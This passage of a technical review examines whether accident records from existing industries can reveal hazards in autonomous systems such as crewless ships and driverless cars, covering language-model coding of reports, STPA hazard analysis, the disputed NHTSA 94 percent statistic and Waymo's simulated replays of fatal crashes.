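|---|---|---|
| Construction | 83.9% | 91.9% |
| Metalworking | 78.3% | 88.9% |
| Chemicals and plastics | 76.7% | 87.3% |
| Cleaning company | 70.1% | 81.3% |

The language model lost only three to five points when the industry changed, which is good evidence that it can sort another industry's reports. But it was recognising the parts of an accident story, which are the same in nearly every accident. A missing guard rail and a corroded gas valve both count as unfavourable conditions, although a designer would deal with them quite differently. Yapi and colleagues say the model doesn't establish why an accident occurred, and they recommend it as a first step before experts compare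 cases.

The drop was larger for the cleaning company, whose own reports averaged fewer than two statements each. Reports from the three industries came from the same national database and averaged about seven. The company also did different work, so the test can't separate the effect of reporting differences from the effect of the work. Differences in how organisations write reports may hinder transfer as much as differences in the work itself.

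### Language models compared with official codes

Newer language models can classify reports without special training, but they can't recover facts that a report leaves out. In *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding*, Bharati, Khatri and Bharati (2026) gave six models short police accounts of 4,194 fatal crashes in Arkansas. The models filled in six fields, such as the type of collision and the lighting, and could answer "unknown". The researchers compared the answers with the official database, which human coders had filled in from the full crash reports.

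The best model, GPT-5.5 in its high setting, matched the database on whether a pedestrian or cyclist was involved in 97.5 percent of crashes, and on the type of collision in 78.8 percent. It matched on lighting in only 0.6 percent, because it nearly always answered "unknown". The accounts averaged only 35 words, and officers probably recorded the lighting on the form rather than in the text. When the six models gave an answer other than "unknown", they agreed with the database 88 to 95 percent of the time.

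The best model's average kappa across the six fields was 0.275, compared with 0.264 for crude keyword rules, such as coding "bicycle" as a cyclist. The test may understate what the models can do, because the researchers ran each model only once and uploaded a whole year of crashes, about 500 accounts, at a time. Still, the small difference is a reason to compare a language model with a simpler method before claiming that it has extracted lessons from accident reports.

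These were also fairly factual fields. Other researchers have begun to use language models for judgements about causes. *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis* (2025) trained a model to assign HFACS categories to American general aviation reports, and *Accident investigation via LLMs reasoning* built HFACS into the instructions for a model that infers human errors from witnesses' accounts. *Enhanced human factor and causation analysis in maritime accidents* (2026) applied language models to reports from eight maritime agencies, which differ in standards, language and structure.

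Such models could code thousands of reports from different industries in the same way, which would remove some of the differences between teams of human coders. But a model that misapplies a category may repeat the mistake in every report, which could make the industries look more alike than they are. Close agreement with expert coders would not show that a cause found in one industry helps to predict accidents in another.

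### An experiment that could settle the question

A direct test would have people predict hazards in one industry from accidents in another, then check the predictions against later accidents. Rail would be a practical target because the European database has gained about 200 investigation reports a year. At that rate, five years would add about 1,000 more.

The researchers would divide engineers into teams and give every team the same description of a railway and the same number of hours to list the 50 hazards it thought most likely to contribute to future accidents. One group of teams would get only the description. Another would also get aviation accident reports, and a third would get older rail reports instead.

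Each hazard would have to name a part of the railway and how it might fail, so that vague entries would not score well. An acceptable entry would be "a driver reads the signal for the neighbouring track" rather than "inadequate training". The researchers would then seal the lists for five years. After that, two assessors who did not know which group had written each list would independently check every hazard against the new accident reports.

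Suppose the results were as follows:

| Material given to the teams | Average number of hazards confirmed, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Description only | 20 |
| Description and aviation reports | 23 |
| Description and older rail reports | 30 |

The older rail reports would have added ten confirmed hazards and the aviation reports three, so the aviation reports would have been about 30 percent as useful as the railway's own. If the aviation teams had also averaged 20 confirmed hazards, reading aviation reports would have helped no more than spending the same hours thinking about the railway.

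The experiment would need many teams. If the number of confirmed hazards per team had a standard deviation of about four within each group, researchers would need roughly 28 teams per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of three hazards between the group averages. With ten teams per group, they could reliably detect only a difference of about five or more.

Language models could replace the teams at much lower cost. But a model's training data may include reports of the accidents it is supposed to predict, so the researchers could count only accidents that happened after that data ended. The training data would still contain a great deal about railways, and a small benefit from the aviation reports might not carry over to engineers who knew less.

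The researchers should also run the experiment in the other direction, with rail reports and an aircraft as the target, since Irshad and Walsh's judgements suggest the results may differ. Railways are an old technology, so a later round should use a target that has hardly any accident record when the teams make their predictions.

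## What an accident record can say about a system that has none

Suppose a company builds a ship much like the invented freighter, but without a crew. Software steers it and runs the engine room, while operators on shore each watch six ships and step in when the software alerts them. This ship is a novel autonomous system because it makes operating decisions without continuous human control and has too little service history for anyone to know how often it has accidents or why. Its designers have to decide which parts of the old freighter's accident report still apply.

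### Four groups of causes

The causes that the new ship faces fall into four groups:

| Group | Example on the freighter | What old records can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Kept from the old system | Seawater corrodes a pipe | How often it leads to an accident, if materials, maintenance and routes stay similar |
| Removed with the operator | An engineer on board falls asleep on watch | How many past accidents involved it, and so the most that removing it could prevent |
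| Changed in form | An operator on shore dismisses an alarm from one of six ships | That the problem can occur, but not how often |
| New | The satellite link fails while software is misreading a sensor | Nothing directly |

Causes that change form are the easiest to misjudge, because their classification depends on how generally they are described. A designer who writes "the engineer on watch silences an alarm" will conclude that removing the engineer removes the cause. If the designer instead writes "a person dismisses an alarm after many false ones", the cause moves to the control centre on shore.

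Hoem, Fjørtoft and Rødseth (2019), in *Addressing the Accidental Risks of Maritime Transportation*, give evidence for the second description. They cite a review of 14 British reports on accidents involving automation on ships' bridges. The review found problems with alarms, training, display layout and people's understanding of the situation. They expect operators on shore to have the same problems. This is a reasonable expectation, but the 14 reports can't show how often someone watching six ships will miss an alarm.

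The benefit of removing the crew is clearest for accidents at work. Hoem and colleagues report 683 deaths in European maritime records from 2012 to 2017. About 290 of them (43 percent) came from events such as slips, falls and being hit by objects. A cargo ship with nobody on board would avoid most of these, regardless of how its software performs. *The Impact of Autonomous Ships on Safety at Sea* (de Vos, Hekkenberg and Valdez Banda, 2021) also starts from the fact that ships with few or no crew put fewer people at risk.

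The benefit is less clear for collisions and groundings. *At least as safe as manned shipping* mentions studies that attribute 70 to 90 percent of maritime accidents to human error, while the European figures that Hoem and her co-authors use attribute 58 percent of accidental events to it. Estimates of the most that automation could prevent therefore depend partly on who coded the accidents.

### A hundred accidents, imagined without crews

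In *Towards the assessment of potential impact of unmanned vessels on maritime transportation*, Wróbel, Montewka and Kujala (2017) read 100 investigation reports on accidents from 1999 to 2015 and judged whether each accident would have been more or less likely on a ship without a crew. They used a maritime version of HFACS and decided which of its categories of cause would matter more or less on such a ship.

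| Type of accident | Reports | Less likely | More likely | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 33 | 24 | 2 | 7 |
| Collision | 19 | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Fire or explosion | 24 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| Flooding | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Loss of stability, structure or buoyancy | 11 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Damage to cargo | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 47 | 16 | 37 |

Groundings and collisions made up 52 percent of this sample but 73 percent of accidents worldwide in 2011–2013. Reweighting the results to match the worldwide share would raise the "less likely" share from 47 to about 60 percent and lower the "more likely" share from 16 to about 12 percent. This correction is rough because the worldwide figure includes accidents near ports, where people may still control autonomous ships.

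The researchers also considered whether the harm would have been greater without a crew, and for fires they concluded that it would have been in 16 of 24 cases. In July 2010, for example, a chemical in a container on the *Charlotte Maersk* overheated in the sun and exploded. The crew needed about a day to control the fire, with help from other ships and an aircraft, and had to open some containers to put out small fires inside. A ship without a crew could have carried the same container, so the cause belongs to the "kept" group, but without a crew the fire would probably have destroyed more than the roughly 160 containers that the ship lost.

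These results depend heavily on the assumption that the control system would properly handle most conditions in normal operation, which almost by definition means avoiding many collisions. Wróbel and his co-authors call the assumption somewhat idealistic and rate only about 30 percent of their results as having low uncertainty. Hoem and colleagues add that the study is based on today's ships with the crew moved ashore, whereas designers of autonomous ships would probably install more backup equipment and machinery that needs less maintenance. That criticism applies mainly to the 16 accidents that Wróbel and his co-authors judged more likely, many of which involved poor maintenance.

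### Accidents that crews prevent

Accident reports also leave out most of what crews do to prevent accidents. The shipping magazine Hansa (2021) raises this problem with using reports from crewed ships to assess unmanned ones, and Wróbel and colleagues list it as a limitation of their own study.

Suppose a fleet has 100 accidents a year, 60 from crew errors and 40 from equipment faults. Its crews also stop 360 equipment faults from becoming accidents, but these don't appear in the accident record. An analyst who sees only the record might expect automation to remove 60 percent of the accidents.

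Without crews, the 400 equipment faults would still happen. If the automation also stopped 90 percent of them, 40 accidents would remain and the analyst would be right. If it stopped only 75 percent, there would be 100 accidents, as many as before. Any accidents from new causes would add to these totals.

Near-miss reports could supply part of the missing number. The international safety code for ships requires crews to report near misses, but Wróbel and his co-authors say the data are not public. Crews also probably don't report every leak they patch or every wrong reading they ignore. Observers on ordinary voyages might provide better data by recording each time someone corrects the equipment.

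### How much trouble-free operation proves

The designers of a new system could measure its accident rate by running it instead of relying on old records, but this takes a very long time when accidents are rare.

Suppose a driverless car has a constant probability *p* of causing a death on each mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which a record with no deaths would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

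e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *pn* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A company needs about 300 million miles of driving without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars' death rate is below one per 100 million miles. A thousand cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would take six years to cover that distance. If one death happens, the company needs about 474 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016) made this argument in *Driving to Safety* and concluded that test driving alone could not establish the safety of driverless cars before they went on sale.

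Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 that the problem is much worse for software that must almost never fail. A common target for critical aircraft functions is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the same rule, demonstrating that rate would take about 3 billion hours of operation without such a failure, or some 340,000 years for a single aircraft. They also calculated that if engineers know nothing else about a program, one that has run for a given time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing.

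The rule also holds only if the system and its surroundings stay the same. If a company changes its software after 200 million miles, the new version may have a fault that the old one lacked. The company can add the next 100 million miles to the total only if it has good reason to think the change made nothing worse. Miles driven on dry motorways also provide little evidence about safety on icy city streets.

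Old accident records could shorten the wait for evidence if they provided reliable information about some causes of accidents. For example, a company developing a self-driving car might rely on existing data for tyre failures and use its test miles to assess the driving software. But the records help only with causes that the new car shares with older ones, and the company probably needs the most evidence about the new causes.

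### The chance of an uncatalogued cause

Another statistical method estimates how complete a catalogue is. Alan Turing devised it while working on wartime codes, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose analysts have sorted 200 accidents by main cause, and 30 types of cause have appeared exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next accident will have a cause not yet in the catalogue is

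30 / 200 = 15 percent.

Each of the 200 accidents can be treated in turn as if it were the latest. For 30 of them, the cause appears nowhere in the other 199.

The estimate depends on how specifically causes are described. With only five broad headings, it would fall to zero, because a new kind of valve failure would go under "equipment".

It also assumes that the next accident comes from the same mixture of causes as the first 200. That may be roughly true of next year's accidents on similar ships, but not of a ship with no crew. Suppose 40 percent of the new ship's accidents come from new causes, and the other 60 percent follow the old mixture. The chance that its next accident has an uncatalogued cause is then

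0.60 × 15% + 0.40 × 100% = 49 percent.

If new causes account for 80 percent of the new ship's accidents, the chance is 83 percent. The old catalogue can't be used to estimate the 40 percent or the 80 percent. The 15 percent isn't a safe minimum either, because many of the causes seen only once may have been unusual crew errors that the new ship can't have.

### Actual risk and predicted risk

Records from earlier new technologies can at least suggest how much designers tend to miss. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, propose that NASA add a margin to calculated risks for this reason. They estimated how many times larger the total risk of several systems was than the part that engineers knew about or had predicted:

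| System | Total risk divided by known or predicted risk | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle, before its 25th flight | About 5 | A later risk model, with and without the lessons of its two accidents |
| Space shuttle, before its 87th flight | About 3 | The same model |
| Nuclear power reactors | 4 to 10 | Actual core-melt accidents and an earlier prediction |
| Soyuz and Molniya rockets | About 10 | The pattern of failures over time |
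| Atlas rocket | About 3 | The pattern of failures over time |
| Delta rocket | About 1 | The pattern of failures over time |

Only the nuclear figure directly compares a prediction with what happened. For the rockets, the researchers inferred the known risk from how failures declined, and most of the programmes had no formal risk assessment. The shuttle and rocket ratios could not have been below 1, because the total risk includes the known risk. They show how large the gap between known and total risk may have been, but they are not evidence that predictions are usually too low.

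The nuclear ratio of actual to predicted accidents could have been below 1, but it is based on very few accidents. The first detailed study of reactor risk predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. By the end of 2012 the world's reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years, so the prediction implied about 0.75 accidents. There had been three: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the prediction had been right, the chance of three or more would have been only about 4 percent. The prediction was probably too low, but with so few accidents the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1 to 12.

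The upper figure of 10 comes from counting only the first 4,000 reactor-years, which contained two of the accidents. Choosing that period after seeing when the accidents happened exaggerates the ratio. Not every estimate has been too low, since the American precursor programme's first estimate of core damage seems to have been too high.

Launch records give simpler evidence that systems are riskier when new. Fifteen rocket families had at least five launches by 1999, and 21 of the 75 launches that made up each family's first five failed, or 28 percent. The long-term failure rate for all 19 families in the data was about 7 percent. Benjamin and colleagues found that the loss rate of the vehicles they examined typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers fixed each cause once a failure revealed it.

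They suggest adding a margin of about four times the known risk for a new system with unfamiliar technology, strong time pressure and managers who care at least as much about cost or schedule as about safety. If engineers calculate a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing such a vehicle, NASA should plan for about 1 in 200. They suggest a margin of one or two times the known risk for better conditions, and up to nine times for the worst. One inconsistency shows how rough these figures are. They cite Delta to justify a margin of one, which implies a ratio of total to known risk of 2, but elsewhere they put Delta's ratio at about 1.

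An autonomous ship's designers could use such a margin as a warning but not as a measurement, because the guidelines assume that the known risk agrees with results from similar systems that have long operating records and full risk assessments. There may be no such systems. Even a correct margin would not show which causes are missing.

### Starting from a description of the system

Prospective methods look for those causes in the design. One of the best known is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed from her model of accidents as failures of control. In this model, a controller, such as a captain or a computer program, gives commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller chooses commands based on its picture of the process. If that picture is wrong, a command can be dangerous even if no part has broken.

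*Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) summarises the four steps of STPA. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent, draw the system as a hierarchy of controllers, identify commands that could be unsafe, and work out what could cause each one.

A small passenger ferry without a crew shows how the third step works. It has to leave the pier after people board, so one of its commands is "undock". STPA asks about four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

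| Question | Possible answer for "undock" |
|---|---|
| What if the system does not give the command? | The ferry stays beside a burning pier |
| What if it gives the command at the wrong moment? | The ferry leaves with a passenger in the doorway |
| What if the command comes too early or too late? | The ferry leaves before the gate on the pier has closed |
| What if the command stops too soon or lasts too long? | The ferry releases only one of its lines and swings into another boat |

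In the fourth step, the analyst asks why the software might undock with someone in the doorway. Perhaps the door has closed on the strap of a passenger's bag, and the sensor reports "closed" because the strap is thinner than the smallest gap the sensor can detect. The sensor meets its specification and the software follows its rules, so an analyst looking only for broken parts could miss the problem. An analyst using this method can find it even if no ferry has ever had such an accident, but one who has read about people caught in train doors is more likely to think of the strap.

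ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, deals with the same kind of problem. According to Neurohr and colleagues, it complements ISO 26262, which covers risks from system failures. ISO 21448 covers risks that arise without a failure, because the specification is incomplete, the technology has limits, or people misuse the vehicle in foreseeable ways. An example would be a camera that has no fault but can't pick out a white lorry against a bright sky. The standard divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers try to make the known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe, and test widely to find unknown ones. They can't count the unknown ones that remain, so they still need a statistical argument, which has the limits of the 3/*n* rule.

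UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, reuses past experience more openly. It calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. It also includes long lists of prompts, many of them drawn from earlier failures and engineering experience. Developers have to address each prompt or explain why it does not apply. The topics range from insects on camera lenses to the choice of learning algorithm. Developers can use past accidents as a source of questions in this way even though accident frequencies are unreliable.

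### Two ferries in Turku

*A systemic hazard analysis and management process for the concept design phase* (Valdez Banda, Kannos and colleagues, 2019) applied a process based on STPA to two ferries planned for the Finnish city of Turku, neither of which had a detailed design yet. One would carry passengers about 100 metres across the Aura River, and the other about 8 kilometres to an island.

The researchers worked as follows:

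1. They listed 10 types of accident, starting from European accident statistics and expert opinion, and 15 hazards that could lead to them.
2. They described the possible causes and effects of each hazard and proposed ways to reduce it. For a sensor that fails to detect objects, the causes included ice, dirt, loss of power and objects that no sensor could detect.
3. They turned the proposals into safety controls, such as a second type of sensor and a backup power supply.
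4. They asked how each control could itself fail. The backup supply might be uncharged, switch on too slowly or run out too soon, and one cause might disable several sensors at once.
5. They recorded what each control was for and which accidents it should prevent or limit.

The result was 73 safety controls. Of these, 20 were meant to eliminate a hazard, 27 to make it less likely, 13 to stop it from causing an accident, and 13 to limit the harm.

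Most of the 15 hazards also apply to ordinary ferries, including strong currents, flooding, overloading, electrical fires and people falling overboard. Only two, errors in the object-detection sensors and failure of the AI software, are clearly specific to the automation. Old accident records could therefore have supplied most of the list, although a crewless ferry has to respond differently when someone falls into the water.

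The analysis is weakest on the new hazards. One entry is "AI software failure", and its controls include thorough testing, robust design, spare computers and adequate cooling. These controls are sensible, but none identifies what the software might get wrong, such as mistaking a canoe for a floating log. The original list also included the hazard that the ferry might misapply the international rules for avoiding collisions, but the experts removed it because it was complicated enough to need a separate study. Valdez Banda and colleagues don't claim their lists are complete, and intended them as a starting point for later design work.

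### Why these methods also need experience

In *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty*, McCormick, Graydon and colleagues argue that no method of hazard analysis can make up for missing knowledge. McCormick is a retired certification specialist, and his co-authors work at NASA. They point out that in STPA and older methods alike, analysts work through a design by asking "what if" questions, which they can answer only with outcomes they can imagine. An analyst who had never heard of fire could examine a leaking fuel pipe beside a hot duct and notice the leak but miss the fire hazard.

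Their real examples are physical effects that engineers did not understand until something went wrong:

- Hail behaves differently from water inside a jet engine. Engineers learned this after both engines of an airliner lost power near New Orleans.
- Ice in fuel becomes especially troublesome in a certain "sticky" range of temperatures. This became clear after a Boeing 777 landed short of the runway at Heathrow in 2008.
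- Volcanic ash can stop every engine on an aircraft, which few people appreciated before an incident over Indonesia in 1982.

In each case, analysts could have drawn a perfect diagram of the aircraft's controls and still missed the problem. The examples also support keeping accident catalogues, since later designers of jet engines can check for problems with hail. McCormick and his co-authors chose these cases because analysis had missed the hazard, and they don't report how often analysts find a new hazard before it causes harm. The cases therefore show that the methods are incomplete, but they don't show that the methods usually fail.

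McCormick and colleagues note that an experienced engineer may also have learned lessons that are wrong for a new system. They mention the saying that engineers often make a bridge safer by adding material, but make software safer by removing code.

The questions that analysts ask also come from experience. In a HAZOP study, a method from the chemical industry, a team combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" with each function of a system. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) adapted the method for an autonomous underwater vehicle in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. By combining "no" with "action", they identified the hazard that the vehicle drifts off course after its camera stops sending data. They had to redefine some of the words for the machine-learning parts, so that "less" meant too little data instead of too little water. They describe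 the existing guide words as unproven for machine learning.

Accident-based and prospective methods can therefore both miss hazards, but for different reasons. A catalogue of accidents can suggest that a strap may get caught in a door, but it can't show where the new ferry has doors or what the software does when one closes. STPA leads the analyst to examine every door and every command, but it relies on the analyst to know that a strap can get caught. Using both should find more hazards than using either alone, though neither can prove that the list is complete or show how often each hazard will cause harm.

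Since some hazards will remain unknown, McCormick and his co-authors recommend using new technology first where a failure would do little damage. For example, a company could fly an autonomous crop sprayer over a field with nobody in it and investigate every crash. If the sprayer completed 30,000 flights without losing control, the 3/*n* rule would put the upper bound at about one loss of control in 10,000 flights. That rate would be far too high for an air taxi. The bound also would not apply in a city, where the aircraft would encounter buildings, radio interference and other traffic that the field did not have.

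## Human crash data applied to automated driving

The fullest attempt so far to assess an autonomous system using another system's accidents is probably in automated driving. Police and researchers have recorded millions of crashes by human drivers, and driverless cars use the same roads, obey the same signals and meet the same pedestrians. Designers of crewless ships and air taxis have far less relevant accident data, so if engineers can't learn much about driverless cars from human crashes, they are unlikely to do better with these other systems.

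### What the 94 percent figure counts

The best-known statistic in the field is that human error causes 94 percent of crashes. It comes from a survey that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, carried out from 2005 to 2007. According to NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), researchers monitored police and ambulance radio and tried to reach each crash before anyone cleared the scene. A crash qualified only if it happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, an ambulance crew had been sent, and at least one car or other light vehicle needed towing. The agency weighted 5,471 such crashes to represent about 2.19 million nationwide.

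The researchers described each crash as a short chain of events:

1. The movement is what the vehicle was doing beforehand, such as going straight.
2. The critical event made the crash imminent, such as drifting over a lane line.
3. The critical reason is the immediate reason for the critical event, and often the last failure before the crash. Researchers normally assigned one per crash.
4. Associated factors are other conditions that were present, such as rain or fatigue. Researchers listed them without judging whether they had contributed.

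NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) reports that researchers assigned the critical reason to a driver in 94 percent of crashes, to a vehicle in 2 percent, and to the road or weather in 2 percent. They could not decide on the remaining 2 percent. The fact sheet warns against interpreting the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as an assignment of fault.

Two of the survey's cases show why the warning matters. In one, the driver of a pickup truck lost control in heavy rain while passing a minivan on a bend. The truck's rear tyres had only 1/32 of an inch of tread (about 0.8 millimetres), and the driver felt the back of the truck slip. The researchers assigned the critical reason to the driver, for going too fast for the conditions. In the other, a driver went through a stop sign completely hidden by overgrown branches, and the researchers assigned the critical reason to the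 road.

A self-driving pickup with the same worn tyres might also have slid, unless its software slowed it down to allow for them. A self-driving car with a stored map of stop signs would probably have stopped at the hidden one. Using the critical reason to predict which crash automation would prevent could therefore have given the wrong answer in both cases.

The survey probably also undercounts vehicle faults, because researchers mostly inspected the vehicles from the outside. They could see a bald tyre but might miss a fault in the engine or electronics.

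NHTSA did not always follow its own warning. The part of its website that promoted automated vehicles attributed 94 percent of "serious crashes" to human error, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. But 48 percent of the drivers in the survey were uninjured, and only 0.8 percent died. Fatal and minor accidents often have different causes, so the survey is weak evidence about fatal crashes.

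Some people have gone further and concluded that driverless cars would be almost 20 times safer, which Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Driving* lists among the myths about the technology. If only 6 of every 100 crashes remained, the cars would be about 17 times safer, but they would have to avoid all of the other 94 and cause none of their own. If they avoided three-quarters of the 94, still had the other 6, and had 20 crashes of new kinds, they would be twice as safe, with about 50 crashes for every 100 that human drivers have.

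The objection dates back to at least 2013, when Smith's *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes* pointed out that automation shifts some error from the driver to the designer. A NHTSA official nevertheless told Congress in 2017 that human choice and error were behind more than 90 percent of serious crashes, as Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020) recounts. NHTSA removed the figure from its materials in January 2022, days after Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, criticised it in the press, according to Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022).

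Human error can be both a consequence and a cause, although Homendy (2026) has since argued, in a statement on aviation safety, that in complex systems it is a consequence and not a cause. In another of the survey's cases, a driver turned left across an oncoming car because headlight glare had made the gap hard to judge. Her mistake was partly a consequence of the glare, and it led to the collision.

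### Crashes that better perception would prevent

In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, asked a better question of the same survey. Its researchers wanted to know which crashes would disappear if vehicles perceived the road better than people do and were never drunk, ill or asleep, but otherwise took the same risks. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) describes how they reviewed more than 5,000 case files and sorted the drivers' contributory factors into five categories:

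| Category | Examples | Would automation alone prevent the crash? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving | Distraction, poor visibility, noticing a hazard too late | Yes, if this was the only kind of error (23% of crashes) |
| Incapacitation | Alcohol, drugs, illness, falling asleep | Yes (10% of crashes) |
| Predicting | Misjudging a gap or another driver's speed | Not necessarily |
| Planning and deciding | Speeding, following too closely, illegal manoeuvres | Not necessarily |
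| Execution and performance | Overcorrecting, choosing the wrong evasive manoeuvre | Not necessarily |

The first two rows add up to about a third of all crashes. Even this estimate assumes that every vehicle on the road is self-driving, with perfect sensors and systems that never malfunction.

Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a group that includes self-driving companies, objected that automated cars would also obey the law. Fudzilla's *Self driving cars will only stop a third of US crashes* reports that, by the group's reading of the same study, 72 percent of crashes were avoidable if those due to speeding and traffic violations were included. The lower estimate assumes a car that perceives perfectly but takes the same risks as a human driver, and the higher one assumes that the car also obeys speed limits and other traffic laws. The difference of about 39 percentage points depends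 on what designers choose to build, which nobody can determine from crash records. IIHS made a similar point, saying that designers would have to put safety ahead of passengers' wish to arrive sooner.

The estimate of a third was probably too low even for the first kind of car, because the 23 percent excludes crashes that involved errors of both perception and execution. If a driver looks up from a phone too late and then swerves the wrong way, the crash is excluded, even though a car that noticed the hazard in time would not have needed to swerve.

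The question has become less hypothetical since 2020. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, designed its software not to exceed the speed limit, so its cars are closer to the second kind. Researchers can now compare the crash rates of driverless fleets directly with those of human drivers. The survey is also old. Its most recent crash was in December 2007, before most drivers had smartphones or automatic emergency braking. In 2008, NHTSA called the survey's predecessor, a 1979 study from Indiana, seriously outdated because vehicles and drivers' habits had changed.

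### Turning crash records into test scenarios

Developers who don't trust the statistics about causes in crash records can still use the records to build scenario catalogues. A scenario catalogue is a collection of traffic situations, each with a road layout and the movements of everyone involved, that developers run in a simulator or on a test track. These catalogues supply some of the known hazardous scenarios that ISO 21448 expects developers to address.

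Szénási's *Analysis of historical road accident data supporting autonomous vehicle control strategies* summarises a 2017 study by Nitsche and colleagues that sorted about 1,000 British crashes at junctions into 13 groups. The researchers used k-medoids, a clustering method that forms each group around its most typical member. They then searched each group for features that tended to occur together. A hypothetical example is darkness, a wet road and a car turning across a motorcycle. A developer can test 13 kinds of situation much more thoroughly than 1,000 separate crashes, but grouping by what is typical also hides the most unusual crashes, and those may be the ones that software handles worst.

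Szénási's own method is to group crashes that lie close together on the map and look for what they have in common, so that a self-driving car could slow down before it reaches a dangerous place. He cites a British model in which each 1 km/h change in average speed changes the risk of an accident by about 3 percent.

Chance can create many false black spots, as Szénási recognises. Hungary, for example, counts a stretch of rural road of up to 100 metres as a black spot if it has had at least three accidents in three years. If a country had 100,000 such stretches, all equally safe and averaging 0.3 accidents in three years, about 360 would qualify by chance. Some real black spots will also be less dangerous for an automated car. A bend where people crash because they speed is not especially dangerous for a car that keeps to the speed limit, although an unfenced playground beside the road is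 still a hazard.

The same problem arises when developers decide how often to test each scenario. In NHTSA's survey, 22 percent of the vehicles with a critical reason had run off the edge of the road. A developer who matched that share would devote more than a fifth of all tests to a type of crash that may be rare when no driver can fall asleep at the wheel. Human crash records are more useful for choosing which scenarios to test than for deciding how much weight to give each one.

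Crash databases also tend to leave out mild crashes. NHTSA's survey, for example, included only crashes that required a tow. *Model-based generation of representative rear-end crash scenarios across the full severity range* (2024) addresses this gap for rear-end crashes by generating scenarios from pre-crash data.

Language models have recently made it quicker to turn written reports into simulations. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) converts crash reports into formal descriptions of traffic scenes, then runs the scenes in a simulator with Autoware, an open-source driving system. In one crash, a driver fell asleep and drifted across the centre line into an oncoming car. Two assessors rated 20 of the simulated scenes against the original reports, on a four-point scale from "match" to "no match". They found that the scenes kept most of the reports'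 meaning, especially on roads with a regular layout.

This test measures how well the software extracts information from crash reports, using a small sample. A report that a car "drifted to the left" is consistent with many speeds and angles, but the simulation has to use one of each. An automated car might avoid the collision at one speed and not at another, although both simulations would match the report.

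### Waymo's replays of fatal crashes

Reconstruction studies estimate what an automated system would have done in particular crashes. The most detailed is *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021). All six researchers worked for Waymo and tested the company's software in its own simulator.

They turned to simulation because severe crashes are so rare. Waymo's cars had driven 6.1 million miles in 2019 without one, which by the 3/*n* rule shows only that the rate was below about one in 2 million miles. The study had six main steps:

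1. The researchers identified all 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo runs its taxis. They obtained usable records for 91.
2. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the movements of everyone involved. Its engineers did not know that Waymo would use their work, or why.
3. The researchers labelled the road user whose surprising action started each crash the initiator, and the other party, if there was one, the responder.
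4. They removed roles that a Waymo car could not take, such as those of pedestrians and motorcyclists, along with roles on unmapped roads or roads with speed limits above 45 mph. This left 91 roles in 72 crashes.
5. They put the simulated car into one role at a time. If the human had been speeding, they adjusted the car's starting point so that it would still meet the other party while driving at its own normal speed. The other party made no attempt to avoid it.
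6. They ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result.

| Role | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Crash unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The perfect score in the initiator role is less informative than it appears. To avoid starting these crashes, the software had to stop at red lights, stay in its lane and wait for a gap before turning. Most people do these things nearly every time. A human driver who failed in one of every 10,000 such situations would have a 99.5 percent chance of passing all 52 tests. The original drivers are a poor comparison group because the researchers selected them for having failed.

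The responder results are more useful because the software had to respond to someone else's mistake. It avoided 32 crashes, 20 of them without hard braking or sharp steering, for example by keeping a safe distance beforehand. In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the automated vehicle from behind.

Waymo's public summary, *Replaying real life* (2021), combines avoided and less severe crashes into a success rate of 100 percent, excluding crashes in which another vehicle struck the car from behind. The reductions in severity varied widely. The estimated risk of a serious injury fell from 11 to 0.7 percent in one crash, but only from 48 to 37 percent in another, because the car still hit a motorcycle at 35 mph.

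Small errors in a reconstruction could also change a result. A car at 40 mph covers about 5.4 metres in 0.3 seconds, more than the length of most cars, so a 0.3-second error in the timing of another driver's turn can determine whether the two cars collide. The researchers used only one reconstruction of each crash and did not estimate this uncertainty.

A national sample of crashes would have been larger, but crashes differ from place to place. Chandler, for instance, has a higher share of collisions between crossing vehicles than the rest of the Phoenix area. Using local crashes made the tests more relevant to Waymo's taxis there, but less informative about how the same software would perform in a snowy city.

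### Comparison with an attentive driver

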